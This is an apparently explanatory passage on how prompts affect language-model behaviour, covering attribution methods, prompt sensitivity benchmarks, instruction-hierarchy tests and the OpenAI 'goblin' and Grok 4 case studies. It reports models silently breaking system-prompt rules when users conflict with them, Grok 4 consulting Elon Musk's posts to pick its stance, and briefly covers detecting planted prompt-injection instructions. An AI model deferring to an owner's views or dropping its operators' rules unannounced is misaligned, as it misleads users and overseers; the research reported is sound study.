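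Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 70% of programming tasks and the new one on 67%. An engineer runs each version on its own random sample of tasks and compares the two success rates. She is willing to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and she wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of runs per version is:

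`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, the part in square brackets is 0.431 and the denominator is 0.0009. The result is about 3,760 runs for each version, or 7,520 altogether.

A team that ran 200 tasks per version would have about a one in ten chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. This quickly gets expensive for a coding agent, since one task can take many minutes and many calls to the model.

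Paired tests are cheaper. The engineer gives both versions the same tasks, and looks at the ones where exactly one version succeeds. Some tasks are so easy that both versions pass, and some so hard that both fail. In separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the easy tasks, and this luck adds noise to the comparison. Pairing removes it. If D is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, the number of tasks is approximately:

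`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the engineer needs about 865 tasks, each run once per version. If they disagree on 30%, she needs about 2,610. If success on a task with one prompt were unrelated to success with the other, the versions would disagree on 43% of tasks, and she would again need 3,760. Some disagreement is due to chance, because the same prompt can pass a task once and fail it the next time. She can reduce this by running every task several times and comparing averages.

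Line-by-line ablation can also produce false alarms. Suppose a system prompt has 40 lines, none of which affects the score. If the engineer tests the removal of each line at 5% significance, she should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, she has an 87% chance of at least one. She can require stronger evidence for each line, but the simplest correction takes about twice as many runs per line. It is usually better to retest the few suspicious lines on new tasks. Anthropic's drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both results came from the same test.

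More runs would not have helped the earlier tests reveal the drop if their tasks were unsuitable. A limit on the text between tool calls can do little to worsen performance on a task that needs only one call. Anthropic found the drop after broadening its tests, so unsuitable tasks may well have been the main reason it missed the drop earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell without the sample sizes.

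### Which part of the input produced one answer?

A test set measures average behaviour, but the customer with the tent complained about a single answer. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to that answer.

Engineers usually change part of the input and have the model calculate how probable its original answer is given the change. This takes one run per change and avoids the randomness of sampling new answers. If the provider doesn't supply these probabilities, engineers have to run each changed input repeatedly and count how often the original answer recurs.

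The simplest method is leave-one-out. For part i of the input x and an answer y, the score is:

`score_i = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without part i)`

Suppose the probability of "60" in the bot's answer is 0.95 with the old returns page and 0.05 without it. The page's score is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Removing the page on delivery charges leaves the probability at 0.95, so that page's score is zero. Scoring "60" rather than the whole sentence is sensible here because a deletion might change the wording of a reply without changing its meaning.

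Leave-one-out needs one run for each part, plus one for the intact input. This is practical for the refund input, which has nine parts, but less so for a Wikipedia article split into sentences, since there can be several hundred.

Gradients are much cheaper. The calculation that trains a soft prompt also works on an ordinary prompt, where it shows how sensitive the answer is to each token. If e_i is the vector for token i, two common scores are:

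`gradient norm: ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖, taken with respect to e_i`

`gradient times input: e_i · ∇ log p(y | x), taken with respect to e_i`

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows these scores to developers at Google and elsewhere. The developer selects part of the output, and the tool shades the earlier text according to its score. Several thousand separately shaded tokens are hard to read, so the tool can add up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph. Adding them up can make long passages look more important than they are, although the researchers say this caused little trouble in their examples.

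One program recommends dishes from a menu, and its prompt includes three worked examples for the model to imitate. During testing, the model tells a user who can't eat eggs that a quiche is "worth trying". The developer selects this recommendation, and the tool strongly shades a line in one of the worked examples, which says that onion soup contains onions and that the diner dislikes them. That line is correct, but the next one recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake, and the developer fixes it. The shading narrows the search, but the developer still has to read the text to spot the contradiction.

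In another example, the model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, and the shading is spread thinly over all the earlier numbers. The developer removes some calculation notes from the prompt. The shading then concentrates on the numbers that matter, as one would hope, but the model still gets the problem wrong.

Tenney and colleagues write that most methods of this type do not causally predict what a model will do, and they offer the scores as a guide to where to look. They work through example cases but do not measure whether developers find faults faster. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a token's vector. Deleting a sentence is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect.

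### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts at once, at random, and work out afterwards which deletions mattered. Divide the context into d sentences and let v be a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "delete". Let f(v) be the probability of the original answer after the deletions. The method draws 32 random lists, in which every sentence has an even chance of surviving, and calculates f for each. Then it fits this formula:

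`log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d`

The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. The left side is a probability rescaled to take any value, which suits a sum better than a number between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes the same two choices and explains that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text.

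That sparsity is also why 32 runs can be enough for an article of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples. Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as sentences. But if only k of the d sentences matter, a known result in statistics shows that roughly k × log d runs are needed, so a long article with two important sentences needs only slightly more runs than a short one.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They also deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed weights correctly ranked the resulting probabilities. The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

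With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradient norms, similarity of meaning, leave-one-out and a score based on the model's attention (the weights with which it draws on earlier tokens). The attention score came close to ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave similar results. All these models are modest by 2026 standards, and each run used a single question about a document, without the long histories and tool results of a coding agent.

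ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. It ranked the planted text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of a similarly small set of machine-generated attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama. The paper's summary reports "more than 95% of the time", which is true only if one pools the three sets, so that the much larger Llama set raises the average.

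In one of the cases counted as misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York State, and the researchers blamed gibberish they had planted. ContextCite instead gave the top score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the gibberish, which suggests that ContextCite was right not to rank it first.

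Cohen-Wang and colleagues list several ways in which the scores can mislead. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may not be traced to any source, because it follows from the first. Something similar could happen with the bot's reply about the tent. If the bot first writes that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, and then that the customer has 15 days left, the old returns page may get a low score for the second sentence.

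Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. If an engineer removes the sentence that introduces Charlie, the "he" in the next sentence refers to John. The method also requires about 32 times as much computation per answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and engineers can reserve them for answers that draw complaints.

### Repeated and interacting passages

Leave-one-out fails most seriously when passages repeat or depend on each other. Suppose the camping shop had also copied the 60-day rule into its FAQ page, and the search retrieved both pages. The engineer deletes the returns page and the bot still says 60 days. She restores it and deletes the FAQ page, with the same result. Leave-one-out would therefore lead her to rule out both pages, although together they caused the error.

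One remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Put the passages in a random order, add them to the input one by one, and record how much the probability of the answer rises when each arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

`φ_i = average over orders of [V(earlier passages and i) − V(earlier passages)]`

V is the probability of the answer, or its logarithm, with only those passages present. If the prompt contains two copies of the rule, whichever is added first gets all the credit in that order, so each gets half on average. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing answers through long inputs, uses Shapley values to address the limits of leave-one-out and estimates them from a sample of random orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two approaches and found leave-one-out less accurate than Shapley values but reasonable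 when compute is limited.

Shapley values still leave out something an engineer needs. Compare the two copies of the rule with a case in which the bot needs two separate facts to say "you can return it", namely the 60-day rule and the purchase date 45 days ago. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the probability of the answer is either 0 or 1:

| | Two copies of one rule | Two facts needed together |
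|---|---|---|
| Neither passage present | 0 | 0 |
| Only one present | 1 | 0 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Weight of each in a simple linear fit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The linear fit is ContextCite's without the rescaling and the penalty. It gives the same scores in both columns, as does the Shapley value, yet the repairs are opposite. Removing either passage stops the answer in the right-hand column, whereas in the left-hand column the engineer has to remove both. The last row tells the cases apart. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper about models that control robots, defines the interaction of parts i and j as:

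`I = average over S of [V(S, i and j) − V(S and i) − V(S and j) + V(S)]`

where S is a random selection of the other parts. A positive value suggests that the parts work together. A negative one suggests that they duplicate each other, or that one suppresses the other. The drawback is the number of pairs. Nine parts have 36 pairs, but 100 sentences have 4,950.

The linear fit gets worse as the prompt repeats the rule more times. With five copies, each one matters only when the random deletions remove the other four, so its weight falls to 1/16. A penalty on weights could easily reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method fails in such cases, and advise users to leave a few random deletions out of the fit and check whether the formula predicts their effects.

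Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured what looks like this problem. They compared a Llama model's accuracy with the whole context and with none, and called the difference the gain. Given only the passage that a method called TokenShapley ranked first, the model recovered 46% of the gain. Given everything except that passage, it lost only 6%. The top passage was useful, but the others could mostly replace it.

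An engineer who suspects duplicates can search the input for "60 days" and delete every passage that contains it in a single run, which takes less computation than scoring every pair. This works because the input is text, but it would miss a page that said "two months".

### Faster scores and knowledge in the weights

Much of the later research is about reducing the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with several shortcuts. For example, it can score large sections first and then look inside only the important ones, or use a smaller model to discard passages that are unlikely to matter before the full model runs. Keeping more passages makes the result more accurate but slower to compute.

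Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and estimate the leave-one-out score of every token with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. They give each token a dial that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, fully suppressed. The effect of turning a dial all the way is a sum of terms. The first is the gradient, which one calculation supplies for every token at once, and the later terms correct for curvature. The method estimates those corrections from random combinations of dials, and computes the score directly for the few tokens where the estimate is least reliable. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows as:

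`√log(1/ε) / ε`

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires "stability", meaning that the later terms shrink fast enough, and they caution that some ways of building the dials won't meet this condition. Their measurements on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a small retrieval task were consistent with stability, but this test was far smaller in scale than a commercial model with an input of 100,000 tokens. The method also needs gradients, so a developer who can only send text to a provider's servers can't use it. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would give two copies of the refund rule a score of zero each.

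Passage scores can also mislead when a model already knows from training what a passage says. Removing the passage then changes little, so it gets a low score even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues tested this with four scoring methods, ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, by giving models extra training on a set of documents and comparing passage scores before and after. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Some of that disagreement may reflect other effects of the extra training.

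They conclude that the scores are unfaithful in such cases, but that depends on what the scores are for. A low score would mislead an auditor who wants to know which documents support an answer, but not an engineer who wants to change the answer, because deleting the passage really would make little difference.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to separate passages the model had learned in training from those that were new to it, but the methods could not do this reliably. As a partial check, an engineer can run the question without any retrieved pages. If the shop's bot still says "60 days", it could have produced the number without the old page, but the engineer still wouldn't know which source it had used when both were available.

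## Can a reader predict a model's behaviour from its prompt?

An instruction can look harmless and still do damage, as the 25-word limit in Claude Code did. Anyone who reads a prompt without running the model has to assume that each instruction does roughly what its words suggest. Researchers have tested that assumption by rewording prompts, moving text within them, contradicting their instructions and adding many more.

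### Small changes of wording and format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. The prompts contained a few worked examples and then a question. On LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and models trained to follow instructions. How well a format worked with one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked with another.

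No reader could have predicted such swings from the prompt, but some may come from how researchers marked the answers. A common method for multiple-choice tests ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Other methods search the reply for a fixed pattern. Either can mark a correct answer as wrong when a new template leads the model to phrase it differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared these methods with a second model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

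On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 prompt templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible with 12 templates and a standard deviation that small. It may be a typo for 0.017.) Rankings of the four open models also became much steadier, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

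This is a good answer to claims about average scores, but it is less reassuring for someone investigating a single reply. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. They had switched off random sampling, so chance in picking tokens does not explain the differences between templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it was 48%. If a new template makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, the average stays the same, but ten customers get a different result.

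Newer models are steadier, though not immune. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that kept the correct answer the same. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each type of change, averaged over the benchmarks, in per cent:

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
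| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Each test ran only once, so some of its losses may be random variation. Paraphrasing barely affected Claude or the open models in the study. This is encouraging for a reader trying to predict a model's behaviour, since a competent developer's prompt is more likely to contain an unusual phrase than a string of typos. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's rewording may be easier for other models to process than a person's.

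Those experiments changed questions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test by Dong and colleagues that changes instructions instead, and gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds on several close variants of it. GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18.3% lower than on the usual test, and the least robust scored 61.8% lower. Part of that drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because succeeding several times is harder than succeeding once.

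Results on the models of late 2026 are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of other consequences. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 questions and kept 262 of the rewrites. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in their choices in response to the rewrites. The researchers caution that this result covers only the kind of rewrite they tested.

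*AlienBench* (2026) found larger shifts in a creative task, in which a model imagines a creature from another planet and is scored mainly on how structurally novel the creature is. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, average scores ran from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. With only ten responses per rewording, chance could account for some of this variation. Still, the version that replaced "creature" with "organism" raised the scores of all four models. A careful reader might have expected that, since plants and microbes are organisms too. But it is hard to see how a reader could have predicted the effect of another version, which added a question about how the creature lives. It lowered Astra's score from 3.1 to 2.1 and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 3.2 to 4.1.

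### The same information in a different place

*Position is Power* compared identifying the user in the system prompt with identifying them in the user's message. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all from 2024. They used 50 descriptions of people, covering ethnicity, politics, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation. In one run, the prompt identified the user as a socialist and asked for 200 words about centrists. The researchers repeated this for every pairing of the user's group and the group described.

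A program then scored how negative each text was. If s_ij is the negativity of a description of group j written for audience i, the spread for group j is:

`B_j = max over i of s_ij − min over i of s_ij`

The researchers averaged B_j over the 50 groups and compared the two placements. When the identity was in the system prompt, the spread was larger by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. For the smaller models from the same companies, in the same order, the differences were 0.227, 0.062 and −0.003, so placement made practically no difference for GPT-4o mini.

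When the system prompt gave a socialist identity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model described centrists as people who draw on both left and right and value pragmatism.

Placement also affected decisions. In 40 scenarios, the models ranked four cases by priority, for example for an organ transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro put case C second and justified its ranking in an imitation of Black American speech. When the user's message gave the identity instead, it put case B second and wrote in its normal style. For five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the identity in the system prompt moved rankings further from those made with no identity than naming it in the user's message did. When the prompt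 only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved more if the hints were in the user's message.

However, the experiment changed the wording as well as the position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity, while the system prompt named the user's identity and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model could reasonably interpret that instruction as a request to adopt the user's views, so it may account for much of the difference. A developer might equally have written it to make answers more relevant to the user, without expecting hostile descriptions of other people.

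*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested the same block of rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. When a block of 160 rules was moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. An auditor who knows the text and its position therefore still needs to know which model received it.

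### When the user disagrees with the system prompt

Providers say that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together. In one example, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five sentences, while the system prompt requires at least ten. The study combined 100 tasks with six such pairs and wrote each combination twice, swapping the rules between the system prompt and the user's message, which gave 1,200 prompts. A program checked which rule each answer satisfied.

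When given only one rule, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt's rule conflicted with another, the models followed the system prompt's rule less often, with averages ranging from 9.6% of answers for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer, more realistic ones. The models seldom mentioned the conflict, so a user would rarely have known about it. They also favoured some rules over others. For example, when the same message asked for both lower case and capitals, all six favoured lower case.

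Models from 2026 do far better on a newer test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) contains 499 scenarios in which a user tries to get a model to break a rule in its system prompt. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The gap between the two studies overstates the progress, because a refusal can count as obeying a prohibition in the newer test, whereas Geng and colleagues gave no credit for an answer that satisfied neither rule. The improvement is probably still real, since the best scores are now close to 100%.

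Compliance varies between instructions in ways that the averages don't show and a reader would struggle to guess. Models kept to a list of permitted topics 97.1% of the time. When a system prompt banned one particular tool, they complied 89.5% of the time, but compliance fell to 53.2% when it banned all tools, even though a total ban is the simpler and stricter rule as written.

Stronger wording improved compliance up to a point. McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of each rule on 99 matched requests. Models followed the plain rules 78.3% of the time. Extra clauses, including one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. The third version also prescribed the wording of a refusal, and compliance fell to 85.0%. Part of the fall is due to a harder test, because the model now had to give the scripted refusal as well as follow the rule. DeepSeek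 V3.1's compliance dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, which a developer who added the script for safety would not have expected.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and other instructions about format, vocabulary and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the other instruction, and the rest showed no preference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. A customer who reads "never discuss competitors" in a product's system prompt can't tell from that sentence whether the model behind the product favours its system prompt.

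### Too many instructions

Real system prompts contain dozens or hundreds of instructions, which readers tend to consider one at a time. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow many instructions together. Their test, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, with each word counting as one instruction. When 500 words were specified, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. According to Kutomanov's review, some reasoning models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while other models declined steadily or began dropping words early. At 150 to 200 instructions, models were noticeably more likely to miss those near the end of the list.

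Those scores are out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for language models, repeated the test. Three of the original models scored within about ten points of their published results at 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words, so the company extended the list. GPT 5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the 5,000. These are a vendor's own tests with few runs, and Arize acknowledges that including a word is only a stand-in for following other kinds of instruction.

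Mixed rules are harder. Eliav asked for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, covering such things as the number of words and paragraphs, the exact closing sentence, and words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke none of them:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
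| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

These results are compatible with Arize's because they count something different. IFScale gives credit for each instruction, while Eliav's figures require every rule to hold in the same essay. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is:

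`P(all n rules) = pⁿ`

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would break at least one of 80 rules in more than half of its answers. This compounding explains only part of the results in the table. Sonnet 5's result for ten rules implies that it follows each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would follow all the rules when given 40, but only 24% did. Each additional rule seems to make the others harder to follow, perhaps partly because a short essay has limited room for required words.

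Models also often fail to meet every requirement in prompts from working products. Kutomanov's review includes AgentIF, a 2025 test based on the system prompts and user requests of real agent applications, in which the best model satisfied every requirement in fewer than 30% of cases. The measured rate can also depend heavily on how answers are checked. In a study the review describes, Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once. A judge model reported that 65.7% of answers satisfied all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did. Judge models work well for deciding whether two answers mean the same, as Hua and colleagues used them, but they can greatly overstate how often answers meet requirements such as having exactly 12 sentences.

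### Evidence of intent and evidence of behaviour

A reader who sees one clear rule in a prompt can reasonably expect a current model to follow it most of the time, provided nothing in the input conflicts with it. Companies would be unlikely to build products on system prompts if models routinely ignored them. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, now an old model, followed instructions given one at a time. It avoided commas, added a title and inserted a licence notice in every test, and it avoided forbidden words in 95% of cases. It did worse at counting, writing the required number of sentences in 73% of cases. In McCauley and colleagues' scenarios where the user did not challenge the system prompt, models passed 96.6% of the time on average.

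Following a prompt most of the time may not be enough. If a shop's bot handled 10,000 chats a month and followed its refund rule in 96.6% of them, 340 customers would get an answer that broke the rule. The benchmark didn't test refund chats, so the real number could be much lower or higher, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text of the rule.

A model can also comply with an instruction that has no effect on its behaviour. The camping shop's bot is told to be polite, and it is, but it would probably be polite anyway. A bot that obeys a ban on commas is clearly affected by the ban, because ordinary English prose is full of commas. A reader can't always tell whether an instruction has an effect without an ablation, which means removing the instruction and comparing the outputs.

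Prompts are better evidence of what their developers wanted than of how the model will behave. The software firm's rule about answering only from retrieved pages shows that the firm wanted to prevent invented policies, whether or not the model followed the rule. That inference can still be wrong, because a developer may have copied the line from a template or left it in from an older model that needed it. In either case, the line may not reflect what the developer wants now. Neumann and colleagues were right to treat intention and compliance as separate assumptions.

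The difference between what a prompt instructs and what the model does matters most when someone uses the prompt to assign or escape blame. Suppose a company's prompt told its chatbot to deny that customers had any right to a refund. That instruction would count heavily against the company even if the model usually ignored it, because somebody wrote it and the company deployed it. An instruction to state refund rights accurately would show good intentions but would be weak evidence that customers received accurate answers. A company that wants credit for such an instruction should also have to produce test results.

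An auditor can use the prompt to decide what to test. For the rule about retrieved pages, she would run the bot's full input with and without the line, using ordinary customer questions. Then she would reword the questions, add a customer who insists that a friend got 90 days, and try a long conversation with many other instructions in force. If she runs 300 independent test chats and the rule holds in all of them, she can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of similar chats, because a rule that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). She would have to repeat the tests whenever the firm changed the model, even if the prompt stayed the same.

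## Which causes of behaviour does the prompt not show?

The answers depend on the model's weights as well as the prompt, and the auditor cannot read the weights, so she has to repeat her tests when the model changes. Settings and other software around the model can also change the answers. Two public investigations, one by OpenAI and one into xAI's Grok, began with a system prompt but traced the behaviour to a cause at least partly outside it.

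### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company did not find this especially alarming.

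The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue in a system prompt. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. Its prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention any creature.

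A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI also examined how it had trained the model. An investigator who had only the prompts might have stopped at the Nerdy prompt, because playful instructions could plausibly lead to playful metaphors and withdrawing the personality would have seemed to fix the problem completely.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a task, a scoring program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare, for the same tasks, answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. The scoring program that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher rewards to the answers that contained those words.

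OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the input. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If mentions tripled with the prompt, for example, they nearly tripled without it, though from a much lower level. This can happen because the same weights produce the answers in both cases, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

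Later training probably reinforced the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers, and some of OpenAI's samples came from its own models. A search of the samples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

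Because OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions, people noticed this line before the company explained it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appeared twice in the same document, but could not explain why it mattered so much. The article raised the possibility that the line was a trap for detecting attacks on the prompt, but suggested that a trap would use more random words. A reader could reasonably guess from the line that the model talked about goblins too much, and one user's chat logs supported that guess. But the line did not show that the habit came from a reward for a personality that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

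OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so users can compare its behaviour with and without them. The comparison would show how well the instructions suppress the habit, but not how the model acquired it.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good but incomplete. The company does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that changing one trait in a model shifts others in structured but hard-to-predict ways, and that in one Qwen model much of this shift did not depend on which trait the researchers had targeted. A rise in goblins outside the Nerdy condition therefore does not by itself prove that the Nerdy reward caused it.

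Researchers outside the company can study parts of the case on small open models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) built training examples by giving a Qwen model the opening of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to include a goblin in every answer. When asked for the time in Perth, the model cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and the answer was "Israel". In another run, described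 in Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*, the model consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and gave the same answer.

People suspected that the system prompt contained an instruction about Musk. Willison asked Grok for its prompt and received a text with no such instruction. For controversial questions, the text told Grok to search for sources representing all sides and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. It also allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The search tool's instructions did not mention Musk either. A model can recite its prompt incorrectly, but Willison thought concealment unlikely because the text allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked.

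When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides, despite the request for one word. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that questions about abortion and the First Amendment also led to searches for Musk's opinions, while a question about the best type of mango did not. These comparisons suggested that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion on a contested subject. It did not always do so, however. In one user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

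Willison's best guess was that the model "knows" that it is Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owns xAI, so it often checks his views when asked for its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of the model's reasoning that fits this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

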